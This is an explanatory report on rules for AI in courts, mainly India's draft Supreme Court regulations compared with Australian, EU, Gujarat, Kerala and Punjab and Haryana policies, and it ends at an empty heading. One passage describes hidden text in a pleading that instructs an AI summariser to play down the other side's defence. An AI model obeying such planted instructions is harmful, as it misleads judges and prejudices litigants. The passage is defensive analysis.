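# Human-in-the-loop safeguards for AI in courts: when judges may use AI output and how parties can contest it

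## AI in courts and the idea of a human in the loop

Courts in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe speech, translate judgments, search case law, sort new filings and sometimes draft text. Usually, a person must review the output before it takes effect and keep the final decision. Lawyers and engineers call this a human in the loop. How much it protects the people in a case depends on who reviews the output, what they compare it with, and whether a party who suspects a mistake can find out that AI was used.

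India is trying to write the condition into rules for every court in the country. The Supreme Court of India (2026) has published a draft of the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (the Draft Regulations), which would cover any AI-assisted step. An AI-assisted step is any act in a case, from preparing a transcript to issuing a judgment, in which someone used an AI output.

### What the tools do

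India's courts had a backlog of over 50 million cases in September 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *India* (2025). Most of the AI tools are meant for routine work that slows those cases down.

Transcription is the furthest along. Trial judges in the southern state of Kerala used to write down each witness's deposition (the record of sworn testimony), dictate it in open court or have a typist take it down, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025). In February 2025, four trial courts in one district began testing Adalat AI, a speech-to-text tool from a nonprofit of the same name. One of the four handles trials for atrocities and sexual violence against women and children, according to LiveLaw's *Kerala High Court Makes AI-Based Transcription Tool Mandatory* (2025), so the test included serious cases.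 The Kerala High Court made the tool compulsory for depositions in every trial court in the state from 1 November 2025. The signed deposition goes into the district courts' case management system, where parties and lawyers can open it. By September 2025, Adalat AI was running in over 3,000 courts across eight states, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice relays reports from some courts that it shortened cases by 30 to 50%. That is a very large effect for a tool that mainly replaces typing, and the figure probably deserves some caution until someone compares these courts with similar ones that don't use the tool.

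The main translation tool is SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software), which the Supreme Court launched in November 2019 to translate its English judgments into regional languages. Press Information Bureau's *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026), a government paper from August, counts over 83,000 translated judgments in 18 languages as of March 2025, including 36,344 in Hindi. The developers found that Indian languages lack a shared legal vocabulary, so the software often had no settled word to choose. Committees in the Supreme Court and High Courts oversee translation quality, but each translated ruling still carries a disclaimer that the Supreme Court is not responsible for mistakes in it.

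Research tools are at an earlier stage. The Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA), built by the government's National Informatics Centre, analyses documents, extracts legal references and organises research material for judges. *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026) reported that the law minister told the lower house of Parliament on 31 July 2026 that LegRAA was still in pilot testing. SUPACE (Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency) is an older and more ambitious system, dating from 2021. It converts a case file into searchable text, answers questions about the file through a chatbot, extracts a chronology and the relevant case law, and includes a word processor for assembling a summary. Judges do not yet use SUPACE routinely, although Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* describes it as though they already rely on it. The Press Information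 Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence*, published in February 2026, calls it experimental and "not yet deployed for regular judicial use".

A court AI tool can be labelled a "pilot" for years while its output reaches many litigants. The Press Information Bureau's August paper lists transcription, translation and LegRAA as initiatives under pilot testing, even though the translation tool had by then produced tens of thousands of published translations.

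### Language models and risk scores

The research and drafting tools that cause most concern use large language models. Developers train these models on a huge body of text to predict which words come next, and the models then write answers by repeatedly adding a likely continuation. Legal citations are easy to imitate because they have a regular form (two names, a year, a law report, a page number). A model can therefore produce a well-formed citation to a case that no court decided, because generating text does not include checking it against a law report. Such output is usually called a hallucination, and the definition in the Draft Regulations also covers subtler errors, such as misstating a real statute or precedent. Developers can reduce the problem by making the system search a database first and write its answer from the results. The National Informatics Centre has built a search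 assistant of this type for Supreme Court judges. But a model can still get the holding wrong when it has retrieved a real judgment.

A risk-scoring tool takes recorded facts about a person, such as age, past arrests or missed hearings, applies weights fitted to other people's histories, and returns a number or category, such as a high chance of reoffending or a low chance of missing a hearing. Its typical errors are wrong forecasts about the individual and the repetition of whatever bias shaped the old records. These errors are much harder for a reviewer to catch than a precedent invented by a language model, because a clerk can check in a few minutes whether a case exists but cannot look up what a defendant will do next month. This difference partly explains why the Draft Regulations permit language models subject to checking but ban risk scoring outright.

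### Approving, checking and deciding

Regulation 3(1)(zb) of the Draft Regulations defines human in the loop as a governance process in which AI outputs undergo "mandatory human review, supervision and verification", and final authority, responsibility and accountability stay with a human at all times. Regulation 20(1)(c) relies on this definition. It bars an AI system from performing adjudication or sentencing "without mandatory Human-in-the-Loop", and treats any output on such questions as advisory. Read literally, the clause allows a system to do some of the judging as long as a human is present. The safeguard therefore depends on what the human actually has to do, and the definition combines at least three things that can occur separately in practice.

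Suppose a judge receives a research memo from an AI tool that cites five judgments in favour of the tenant in an eviction case. The judge could approve the memo by signing it off or adopting it in an order. Approval establishes who is responsible, which has some value, but the judge can give it without reading the five judgments. The judge or a staff member could instead check the memo by opening each judgment in an official law report and confirming that it exists and supports the point. This would catch an invented case but not the omission of a sixth judgment that favours the landlord. To notice the omission, the judge has to decide independently, by reading the file, hearing the arguments and working out an answer without starting from the memo.

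The draft includes all three. Regulation 19(1)(b) requires a nominated officer to certify that a transcript is accurate, which is approval with some review. Regulation 8(3) calls for reasonable care to verify an output before anyone uses it, which is checking. Regulation 20(1)(c) requires "independent judicial evaluation" of outputs on adjudication or sentencing, and regulation 40 gives the officer who supervises a tool full discretion to accept, modify or reject its output. The clauses are not fully consistent, because the definition makes verification mandatory while regulation 8(3) lets the responsible officer dispense with it for written reasons.

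In LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*, Mehta and Nayak (2026) distinguish "genuine critical engagement" from a "nominal rubber-stamp review". An outside observer can't tell the two apart, since both end in a signature, and a busy judge may slip from the first into the second without noticing. The underlying tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, is to give a machine's suggestion less scrutiny than it deserves.

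### Which work, and whose

The stakes depend heavily on the kind of work the AI helps with. An adjudicative function ("adjudicatory" in the draft) applies law to facts to decide a party's rights or duties. An administrative function is court work that does not decide rights or duties, such as registering filings, listing hearings, issuing summonses and keeping records. The Draft Regulations treat the two differently. For example, a tool used only for administrative work can receive a general certificate of reliability, after which nobody has to verify each output before it is used.

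Prokerala's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026) reports Supreme Court judge N V Anjaria's view, offered in September 2026, that AI can find patterns across hundreds of cases but cannot determine what should happen in a particular one. This simple boundary works well at the extremes and less well in the middle. Regulation 3(1)(a) expressly counts the recording of evidence as adjudicatory, even though typing up testimony looks like clerical work. It does so with good reason, because if the software drops a "not" from a witness's answer, the judge may reason impeccably and still find the facts wrongly. Kerala's compulsory transcription tool is therefore adjudicative. Listing cases for hearing is administrative, although a bail applicant whose hearing moves down the queue spends the extra days in jail.

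The human in the loop may also be a court officer. Judges rely on stenographers, translators, research staff and the registry, the office that receives filings and prepares the lists. Regulation 3(1)(u) allows either a judge or a court officer to serve as the "Designated Officer" who supervises a tool, verifies its output and takes responsibility for it, so a member of staff could certify an AI transcript on which a criminal trial depends. Only judges may determine questions of law and fact. Regulation 8(1) makes the officer who made a decision with AI assistance solely accountable for it, and that officer cannot plead a hallucination as an excuse. This is clear enough when a judge used the tool personally, but more awkward when a researcher used it and handed over a memo that doesn't mention it, because the judge is then responsible for AI output they may not know about.

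### The duties behind the safeguards

The case for a human in the loop rests mostly on three obligations that courts owed the parties long before they used software.

Judges must be free of pressure from the parties, the government and anyone else with an interest in the result. Regulation 4(2) allows an AI system only to assist a judge, not to supplant or compromise the judge's independent exercise of authority. One concern is that judges may defer to a machine, and another is who built it. A government agency built LegRAA, and the government is a party to a great many Indian cases. Even without any suspicion of bad faith, that is a reason to want judges who can reach a result without the tool.

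The right of both sides to a hearing is a core part of what Indian and English lawyers call natural justice, which regulation 5(1) preserves. A party can answer the other side's evidence and arguments only after seeing them. If an AI summary leaves out a document, or a research tool supplies a precedent that neither lawyer mentioned, the judge may act on material that the losing side never had a chance to address.

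The judge must also give reasons. The Draft Regulations have no clause on this, but the duty exists elsewhere in Indian law, and regulation 54(3) leaves such obligations intact. The Code of Civil Procedure, for instance, requires a judgment in an ordinary civil suit to state the points for decision, the decision on each and the reasons for it. Reasons show the losing party why it lost and give an appeal court something to examine. An appeal court can correct a bad reason that the trial judge actually held, but it is in a much worse position if a language model wrote plausible reasons for a result the judge reached some other way, or never properly reached at all.

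### India's courts and the status of the draft

India has one hierarchy of courts instead of separate federal and state systems. The Supreme Court's rulings on law bind every other court. Below it are 25 High Courts, each responsible for one or more states or territories, which hear appeals and supervise the district courts where most trials take place. Tribunals decide specialised disputes, such as tax and company insolvency cases. The Supreme Court does not run the High Courts day to day, and in the national court computerisation project its eCommittee sets policy while the High Courts handle implementation. Kerala's High Court could therefore require every trial court in its state to use a transcription tool while other states took different approaches.

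The Draft Regulations come from the Supreme Court's AI Committee, which oversees the judiciary's AI projects under a sitting judge. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) links them to judges' growing concern that fake case law generated by AI had influenced judgments, a problem the Supreme Court also confronted in its 2026 rulings. The committee published the text on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 20 June. On 16 June, after requests for more time, it extended the deadline to 15 July.

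The draft would cover any use of AI in the judicial, adjudicatory or administrative work of the Supreme Court, the High Courts, and all other courts, tribunals and statutory commissions that adjudicate. Under regulation 1(2), the Chief Justice of India would choose when it takes effect in the Supreme Court, and the Chief Justice of each High Court would choose the date for that court and the courts and tribunals within its jurisdiction. Different provisions could take effect on different dates. A Chief Justice could also relax most of the rules for a particular court or tool by giving written reasons, but could not relax the prohibitions in regulation 20. So even after the Supreme Court adopts a final text, a litigant in one state might have protections that a litigant in another lacks. Some High Courts may also need time to set up the AI committees that the draft requires. DAKSH's *AI for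 Justice* (February 2026) found that such committees were "only beginning to emerge".

The regulations do not appear to be in force anywhere yet. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still called them draft rules on 24 November 2026, and by early December no news outlet seems to have reported that any Chief Justice had notified them. For now, an Indian court's use of AI falls under any policy its High Court has adopted, as Kerala's did in 2025, and the general law on evidence, procedure and data protection.

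## Which tasks judges and staff may use AI for

Indian states currently differ on whether a judge may ask an AI tool to summarise a case file. Gujarat's High Court appears to forbid it, Kerala's allows it only with tools the court has approved, and the Draft Regulations would allow it if the summary is checked.

Rule-makers limit the use of AI in courts in different ways. The Draft Regulations and the High Court of Australia list which tasks are permitted and which are forbidden. The European Union's AI Act sorts tools by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. Gujarat's High Court tries to keep AI out of judicial work, even where a judge would review the output.

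Four tasks are good tests of these approaches: scoring the risk that a bail applicant will abscond or reoffend, summarising the pleadings (each side's written statement of its claim or defence), writing a first draft of an order, and prioritising the docket (choosing the sequence in which a court hears its cases).

### Lists of permitted and forbidden tasks

Regulation 19(1) of the draft published by the Supreme Court of India lists eleven groups of AI uses, including transcription, translation, legal research, document summarisation, chatbots for litigants and docket prioritisation. The list is "illustrative and not exhaustive", and even a listed use needs written approval from the Appropriate Authority, which is either a new Apex Body at the Supreme Court or the AI committee of a High Court. Regulation 19(2) lets the same authority approve an unlisted use if it records its reasons. Since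 listed and unlisted uses both need approval and either can get it, the main limits are the prohibitions in regulation 20.

Drafting a judgment is neither a listed permitted use nor a listed prohibition. The closest listed use is automatically generating notices, summonses and other prescribed forms. But the definition of "court process" includes drafting, and regulation 26(2) directs a new Judicial Committee to develop and deploy AI tools "to assist in adjudication". The drafters seem to expect such tools and to have left the decision to whoever approves them.

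Regulation 16 sets a presumption in favour of responsible adoption "unless proved otherwise", and requires every court to actively look for AI tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delay or make administration more efficient. An authority that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons and go no further than the concern requires. It need not give reasons for approving a listed use. Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", adds that courts should favour adoption when other things are equal.

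Suppose a High Court committee has doubts about a summarisation tool, but nobody has measured how often its summaries leave out something important. A cautious rule would require the supplier to show that the tool works. Regulation 16 arguably requires the committee to justify its doubts instead. The committee could answer that an untested tool has not "demonstrably" improved anything and so does not qualify for the presumption. It could also rely on the impact assessment that the draft requires before approval. That seems the better reading, but the text doesn't settle who has to prove what. According to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026), the association of advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court urged caution in deploying AI.

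Australia's highest court, the High Court, has a much shorter list and no presumption. *A Guide to the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued in February, applies to the Justices, their chambers and the administrative staff. They may use AI to summarise long documents, do preliminary legal research, build timelines, proofread, manage schedules and transcribe non-sensitive hearings, if they verify the output. Other uses need formal approval, in some cases from the Chief Justice.

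The Australian guide has only two prohibitions. The first, which is fairly clear, is on using AI to draft the substantive reasoning of a judgment. The second is on using it for any task that "substitutes for judicial discretion or independent analysis". This is much harder to apply in advance because it depends on what the judge does with the output. For example, a judge may use a summary to find the right page or read it instead of the document.

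The guide describes its permitted uses as "generally low risk". That looks optimistic for summaries, since the guide also warns that documents can contain invisible text written to manipulate AI tools. A litigant could hide an instruction in a pleading telling the software to play down the other side's defence. The court sensibly advises going directly to the source document, but doing so takes up much of the time the summary saved.

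### What regulation 20 forbids and leaves open

Regulation 20 of the Indian draft contains nine prohibitions, which it describes as "absolute and non-derogable", but a few have exceptions. Clause (a), for instance, bars using personal data to train an AI system unless the Appropriate Authority approves. The clauses on judging vary greatly in strength.

Clause (b) bars any judgment, order or finding that comes from algorithmic decision-making "alone" or "solely" from AI-generated material, and it requires the human judge to be the "determinative authority". This rules out a fully automatic judgment, but it does little to stop a judge from adopting an AI recommendation after a glance at the file, because the judge can say the outcome rested partly on that glance. The draft's definition of algorithmic decision-making adds to the difficulty because it includes using an output merely to "inform"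 a decision.

Clause (b) also covers only a "judicial outcome", which probably does not include a decision to hear one prisoner's application on Monday and another's on Friday. Regulation 16 may cover such decisions, because it provides that AI shall not replace humans in decision-making, but a registry could argue that the officer who published the list made the decision.

Clause (c) treats AI output on adjudication and sentencing as advice for a judge to evaluate independently. It would still allow an AI tool to draft a judgment or propose a four-year sentence with reasons. The clause doesn't specify how the evaluation stays independent once the judge has read the proposal. It doesn't require the judge to form a view before reading it, and the tool may present a single answer instead of the best case for each side.

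The proviso to regulation 16(1) makes clause (c) harder to interpret, because it forbids deploying AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". After reading the file, a model could use the same analysis to write "the appeal should fail", which is advice, or "the appeal will probably fail", which is a prediction. A supplier could therefore probably avoid the proviso by changing the wording.

Clause (d) is far stricter. It forbids risk scoring "for any purpose" in court processes, even with human review. The ban covers assessments of flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility and credibility. American courts have allowed risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider a risk score, with written warnings about its limits.

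Even so, the scope of clause (d) is unclear in places. The draft defines risk scoring only as estimating the probability of future behaviour, so the definition doesn't cover witness credibility, which is one of the clause's own examples. A program that uses custody dates to work out whether a prisoner has served long enough to qualify for bail should be lawful because it doesn't estimate a probability, even though it evaluates "bail eligibility" in the ordinary sense.

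It is unclear whether the ban on using AI for risk scoring in court processes covers a score produced outside the court, as when the police run a risk tool and the prosecutor attaches the result to a reply opposing bail. The prosecutor could cite clause (h), which lets a party submit AI output as independent evidence after full disclosure. The defence could answer that handling evidence is itself a court process and that the ban covers "any purpose". The defence has the better argument, because a ban limited to scores the court produces would be easy to avoid, but a sentence in the final text would save bail courts from having to decide this.

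Clause (f) forbids AI to "predict, profile, or infer" the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers, so a written assessment that an accused "appears likely to abscond" is unlawful even without a number. The clause also covers some ordinary scheduling software. Estimating which cases will collapse because a witness stays away or a lawyer asks for more time helps courts plan hearing lists, but it involves predicting the conduct of witnesses and lawyers. Regulation 19 permits AI scheduling, but clause (f) rules out some of the information that makes it work well.

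Clause (e) may have the widest reach. It bars any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system from a court process that may materially affect a party's rights or liberty. The draft defines a black box as a system, typically using deep learning, whose logic nobody can explain using identifiable rules or factors. Large language models fit that description well, so read strictly, the clause would forbid the research and summarising tools that regulation 19 permits.

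Language models could probably avoid the ban in clause (e) through the draft's definition of explainability, which covers any system that can generate an account of its reasoning that a non-specialist can follow. A language model will write such an account whenever someone asks, but the account is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Clause (e) could therefore ban most current tools or hardly any, depending on how seriously an AI committee takes this problem. Regulation 7(3) suggests that the drafters intended a milder rule, because it restricts opaque systems only in high-risk applications and subjects them to "heightened scrutiny".

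Where regulation 20 and the presumption in favour of adoption conflict, regulation 20 takes precedence, since no authority may relax it. The presumption therefore applies only to uses that are not prohibited. This leaves very little room for risk scores, but much more for draft judgments and proposed sentences, because clauses (b) and (c) prohibit only AI that acts without a judge. A High Court committee that wanted to refuse a drafting tool would have to justify the refusal in writing, even though the text treats such output as acceptable advice.

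### Sorting tools by risk

The EU's AI Act sets few rules on what judges may do with AI. It classifies a tool as high-risk if its provider (usually the developer) intends it for certain uses. High-risk tools are lawful, but they must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

Point 8(a) of Annex III to the EU AI Act, which SpringLex reproduces, lists as high-risk the AI tools meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a case. Under *Recital 61*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, AI may support judges but not replace them. The recital excludes from the high-risk class purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments.

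In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the European Commission treats research and application as alternatives, although the statute joins them with "and". A tool that only helps to interpret the facts can therefore be high-risk. Point 8(a) doesn't cover mere retrieval, such as a keyword search of past judgments, but it does cover a tool that reads the facts of the case and suggests which precedents apply to them.

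Even a tool that falls within point 8(a) can escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a proper human review takes place;
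- performs a task that is only preparatory to an assessment.

The provider judges for itself whether an exception applies, which is a weakness. The Commission tries to limit it by reading the exceptions narrowly. Scoring or ranking material, or labelling it "useful" and "less useful", goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A provider also can't qualify by splitting a drafting system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses connected parts together. No exception covers a tool that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour, reliability or other personal traits.

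Under clause (c) of regulation 20 in the Indian draft, adding a human in the loop turns a forbidden use into a permitted one. Under the European Commission's reading, however, the provider can't escape the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", and oversight is one of the duties that follow from the classification. The Commission's approach seems sounder, since it is easy to promise that somebody will check the output, and the party most likely to need the protection is one whose judge didn't check it.

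The European approach has its own gap because it relies so heavily on a tool's intended purpose. The Commission's draft leaves ordinary speech-to-text software outside point 8(a), although it acknowledges that transcript errors may affect fundamental rights. The Indian draft is more useful to a witness whom the software has misquoted, because it requires an officer to certify each transcript. General-purpose chatbots are also awkward to classify, because their providers don't usually market them for deciding cases. But if a court repurposes one for a high-risk use, the Act can treat the court as the provider, with the provider's duties.

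The Commission addresses expert reports more clearly than the Indian draft does. A court-appointed psychologist acts on the court's behalf, so an AI tool intended for preparing the psychologist's report can fall within point 8(a). That point does not cover the parties' own experts or lawyers.

None of these duties binds a court yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The guidelines were a consultation draft, so the examples may change. Brazil's National Council of Justice also sorts court AI by risk in its Resolution 615 of 2025.

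### Keeping AI out of judicial work

Gujarat's High Court announced the strictest detailed policy in India on 4 April 2026. It covers the High Court's registry and the district judiciary, and its introduction calls for an "ultra-strict" approach. Clause 8, as reproduced by TaxGuru, prohibits using AI "directly or indirectly" for any aspect of judicial decision-making, including interpreting facts, weighing arguments, and deciding bail or sentences. Nobody may use AI to compose a judgment or final order, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". The policy also forbids using AI to sort evidence, summarise testimony, or draft, correct or summarise a submission.

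The Gujarat High Court's policy bans AI in judging, as several outlets reported, but permits it for many supporting tasks. Judges and staff may use AI for legal research, including the analysis of precedents and statutory interpretation, if they check the results against approved law reports. *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026) also lists translation, transcription and case scheduling among the permitted uses. Judges may use AI to outline a judgment or help with the language of a draft, as long as the legal analysis remains their own.

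The permissions and prohibitions are not entirely consistent. Clause 7 allows AI to generate "a structural outline or framework for a judgment", subject to full review and rewriting. Clause 8 prohibits AI for "judgment preparation", and it applies "notwithstanding any other provision". Outlining the issues and the order in which to decide them is surely part of preparing a judgment, so on a literal reading the prohibition cancels the permission. The drafters presumably didn't intend that, but a trial judge who could face disciplinary proceedings for misreading the policy may not want to risk using AI for an outline.

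Kerala's earlier policy for its district courts, from July 2025, is less detailed. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, judges may not use AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances". They may use approved tools for the purpose the court supplied them for and, under constant human supervision, for routine work such as scheduling. Kerala's rule covers how the judge reaches the result, while Gujarat's also covers who writes the text. Gujarat clearly forbids a judge who has decided a case alone from asking an approved tool to put the reasons into prose. Kerala probably does too, since its policy makes the judge fully responsible for the content of every part of an order, but its wording is less direct.

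Two days after Gujarat, the Punjab and Haryana High Court barred judicial officers from using AI tools to write judgments or do legal research. ThePrint's *Punjab and Haryana HC bars judicial officers from using AI tools* (2026) dates the court's letter to district judges to Monday 6 April. According to Bar and Bench, which quotes the letter, the ban covers tools "including but not limited to" ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta's, and the court warned that it would view any violation seriously. Trial judges in Punjab therefore may not use AI to find precedents, although their counterparts in Gujarat may. Read literally, the ban also covers LegRAA, the research tool that the government built for Indian judges.

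These bans would be somewhat harder to keep if the Draft Regulations came into force. Regulation 16(2) requires written reasons for a restriction and limits it to what the concern requires. Gujarat could cite the concerns in its policy, such as over-reliance and loss of public trust. The Punjab and Haryana instruction, as quoted, gives no reasons. Gujarat's policy is also expressly subject to directions from the Supreme Court. But each Chief Justice would choose the start date, so a High Court could keep its ban for some time by delaying that date.

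### The four tasks under each set of rules

| Rules | Bail risk score | Summary of pleadings | First draft of an order | Docket prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Regulations (India) | Forbidden, even with human review | Permitted with approval and verification | Unlisted; possible with written approval, as advisory output | Permitted, but not by forecasting people's conduct |
| High Court of Australia | Unlisted; forbidden if it replaces the judge's discretion | Permitted with verification | Forbidden for substantive reasoning; other text of an order would need approval | Scheduling and workflow management permitted |
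| EU AI Act, on the Commission's draft reading | High-risk with no exception; forbidden if it predicts crime solely from a profile | Probably high-risk if it selects the key arguments | High-risk with no exception | Probably outside the high-risk class unless it assesses the case |
| Gujarat | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, even with review | Permitted on anonymised metadata |
| Kerala | Forbidden as a way to reach a decision on bail | Not specifically addressed; approved tools only | Forbidden | Permitted under human supervision |
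| Punjab and Haryana | Not addressed | Not addressed, unless it forms part of research or judgment writing | Forbidden for judgments | Not addressed |

Bail risk scores face the strictest rules, though for different reasons in India and the EU. India bans the method itself. In the EU, a bail score would be high-risk because it assists a judge and profiles a person. Article 5 of the EU AI Act also prohibits predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits, so a lawful tool would need to use more than a profile and would still have to meet every requirement for high-risk systems.

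The rules diverge most over summaries, probably because a summary looks clerical but can affect the result. If a tenant pleads both that she paid the rent and that the landlord's eviction notice was defective, a summary that mentions only the rent contains no false statement, but the judge may go into the hearing with the wrong question. The European Commission tries to separate clerical work from the rest. Building a chronology, or extracting facts to group similar claims, can stay outside the high-risk class. Selecting key arguments from a transcript may fall within it, and the same logic should apply to pleadings. Developers will find this line hard to follow, because a decent summary has to leave things out, and choosing what to leave out requires a view of what matters.

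The Indian draft differs from almost every other source on using AI to write orders. The Commission's high-risk examples include a system that drafts orders for payment of undisputed debts, which is among the most routine judicial work. The Indian draft would let the approving authority decide whether to allow a drafting tool, and then rely on the judge to evaluate the output independently. It does not distinguish between a one-line order adjourning a case and a reasoned order refusing bail, though a final version probably should. The main risk in an adjournment order is a wrong date, which anyone can correct. But a bail order depends on a judgment about a person, and the AI's text may already contain that judgment when the judge first reads it.

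Docket prioritisation is regulated most lightly, which is a mistake for some litigants. If a court lists 60 matters but reaches only 40, and software puts a bail application 45th, the applicant spends at least one more night in jail. No judge has refused bail, so the applicant has no reasons to read and no refusal to appeal. The Indian draft classes listing as administrative, so nobody would have to verify each list that a certified scheduling tool produces. Regulation 12(2) partly addresses this by calling for heightened safeguards, including a human in the loop, where an AI application poses a higher risk to personal liberty. But someone would first have to recognise that a scheduling tool poses that risk.

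Gujarat limits scheduling tools to objective, anonymised metadata such as case type, complexity and workload. This keeps names, and so some obvious sources of bias, out of the software. It also means the tool can move all bail cases up the list but can't prioritise one applicant because of serious illness. The Commission's closest example, which it treats as ancillary, is a tool that assigns cases to judges by specialisation and workload. But a tool that read each bail application and ranked it by urgency would be interpreting facts, and the ranking would probably rule out the exception for narrow procedural tasks.

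Indian courts should probably supervise AI programs more closely when the output affects people in custody. A program that orders commercial appeals by filing date needs little supervision. If a program's list determines when a court will hear someone in jail, an officer should look at the bottom of the list every day and have the power to move a case up.

### Whether courts should ban AI drafting altogether

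The best argument for Gujarat's approach is that review comes too late to undo the influence of an AI draft. People who start from someone else's figure or text tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A judge who receives a fluent draft refusing bail may strike out a weak reason and keep the result. Without the draft, the judge would have had to ask first whether to refuse bail at all. If this is right, clause (c) of the Indian draft protects less than it appears to, because the judge's "independent" evaluation starts from the AI's answer. Gujarat's policy includes a similar concern about "gradual over-reliance on AI, less use of human mind".

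With a ban, the court system also doesn't have to determine whether a judge really reviewed an AI-written order or just signed it. At least in principle, it is simpler to ask whether software wrote an order than whether the judge thought hard enough about what the software wrote. Litigants can understand the rule, too. Chief Justice Sunita Agarwal of Gujarat defended the policy in May, explaining that the aim was not to prohibit AI but to prevent situations that might erode public trust, according to LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026).

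Critics usually begin with the backlog. The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC's new AI policy all about?* cites an estimate that India's courts would need "over 300 years" to clear their pending cases at the current pace. The figure should not be treated as a forecast, because it depends heavily on how many new cases arrive each year. But the delays are a real problem. Someone who waits ten years for a judgment has also suffered an injustice, and having the case handled entirely by humans does little to make up for it.

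But the backlog is a weaker argument against a ban on AI drafting than it first appears. Gujarat still permits AI for transcription, translation, research and scheduling, and Kerala requires its trial courts to use it for depositions. Those tools address a good deal of the routine delay. To show that a drafting ban adds years of delay, a critic would need evidence that writing orders is a serious bottleneck and that AI drafts save time after proper checking. The experts in the Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts* want systemic reforms alongside balanced adoption of AI.

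Enforcement is a more serious problem, because an appeal court can't reliably tell from the text whether a judge wrote an order, polished it with AI or had AI compose it. Blocking the tools helps only a little. The High Court of Australia blocks public chatbots on its desktop and laptop computers, but staff can still reach them on court-issued phones and iPads. Gujarat's policy sensibly covers personal devices used for court work, but registries can't easily enforce that rule.

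Judges had also started using these tools before anyone wrote rules. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) describes the Punjab and Haryana High Court's use of ChatGPT in deciding a bail plea as a sign of ad hoc experimentation. That use was at least public, so people could debate it. Under a ban, a judge who uses a chatbot has a strong reason not to disclose it. Gujarat requires research assistants to tell the judge when they have used AI, but an assistant who has used it to summarise testimony can comply only by admitting to misconduct. The ban may therefore reduce AI use but make the remaining use more dangerous, because nobody else knows which text to check.

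The net effect of a ban depends on how many judges obey it, and no Indian court appears to have published figures. Most judges probably follow direct instructions from their High Court, especially when they could be disciplined for disobeying. If so, the risk of hidden use is a reason to keep a ban narrow enough that judges can comply without giving up ordinary tools, not a reason to have no ban.

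The Punjab and Haryana instruction does badly on that test. The Australian guide points out that search engines now put AI-written overviews above their results, and Kerala's policy recognises that legal databases use AI to generate and summarise results. A judge in Punjab who looks up a point of law in the usual way may therefore break the rule without meaning to. A ban only on using AI to compose the reasons for a decision is easier to obey and addresses the anchoring problem more directly.

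It would also allow tools that run after the judge has finished. *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, from the AI Act Service Desk, gives the example of a system that compares a judge's completed draft with the case file and flags factual questions the draft appears not to address. The system doesn't suggest answers or assess credibility, and the European Commission, which runs the service desk, would exempt it from the high-risk class. A tool like this could catch the overlooked eviction notice without giving the judge a result to anchor on. Gujarat's policy, which bars AI from any task that involves evaluating or categorising proof, would probably forbid it.

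## How courts approve and monitor AI tools

Under the Draft Regulations, a court may use an AI tool for a permitted task only after someone has approved it in writing. Audits and incident reports then continue for as long as the tool is in use. For example, a speech-to-text tool for recording witnesses in a state's trial courts goes through the full procedure because recording evidence is adjudicative work.

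The AI Committee of the High Court makes most decisions. It has at least three judges and meets at least once every three months. An AI Secretariat, headed by an officer of district judge rank, handles the day-to-day work. Above them, the Apex Body at the Supreme Court sets minimum standards for every court. Its members include six judges, a senior official from the IT ministry, outside experts and at least one advocate. The Apex Body also has a general power to approve tools, so it is slightly unclear whether a High Court's tool needs one approval or two. The better reading is that it needs only one, because the definition of Appropriate Authority points to whichever body has administrative control of the tool.

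For a High Court's transcription tool, the draft from the Supreme Court of India assigns the stages as follows:

| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (regulation 35) | AI Committee | Must receive an assessment before approving the tool |
| Controlled testing (36) | AI Committee and AI Secretariat | The committee may order a trial outside live cases, which the secretariat supervises |
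| Approval (19, 33 and 46) | AI Committee | Approves the tool and any private supplier in writing |
| AI register (37) | Each court | Records the tool, its approved purpose, assessments, audits and incidents |
| Audit (38) | In-house auditors; the AI Secretariat for private suppliers' tools | Audit at least once a year and report to the AI Committee |
| Incident report (39) | Supervising officer, then AI Secretariat | The officer reports immediately; the secretariat starts remedial measures and informs the committee |
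| Fall-back (42) | AI Secretariat | Switches the court to manual work and notifies the committee within 24 hours |
| Suspension (21) | AI Committee | May suspend the tool after an inquiry into a prohibited use |

### Assessing and testing the tool

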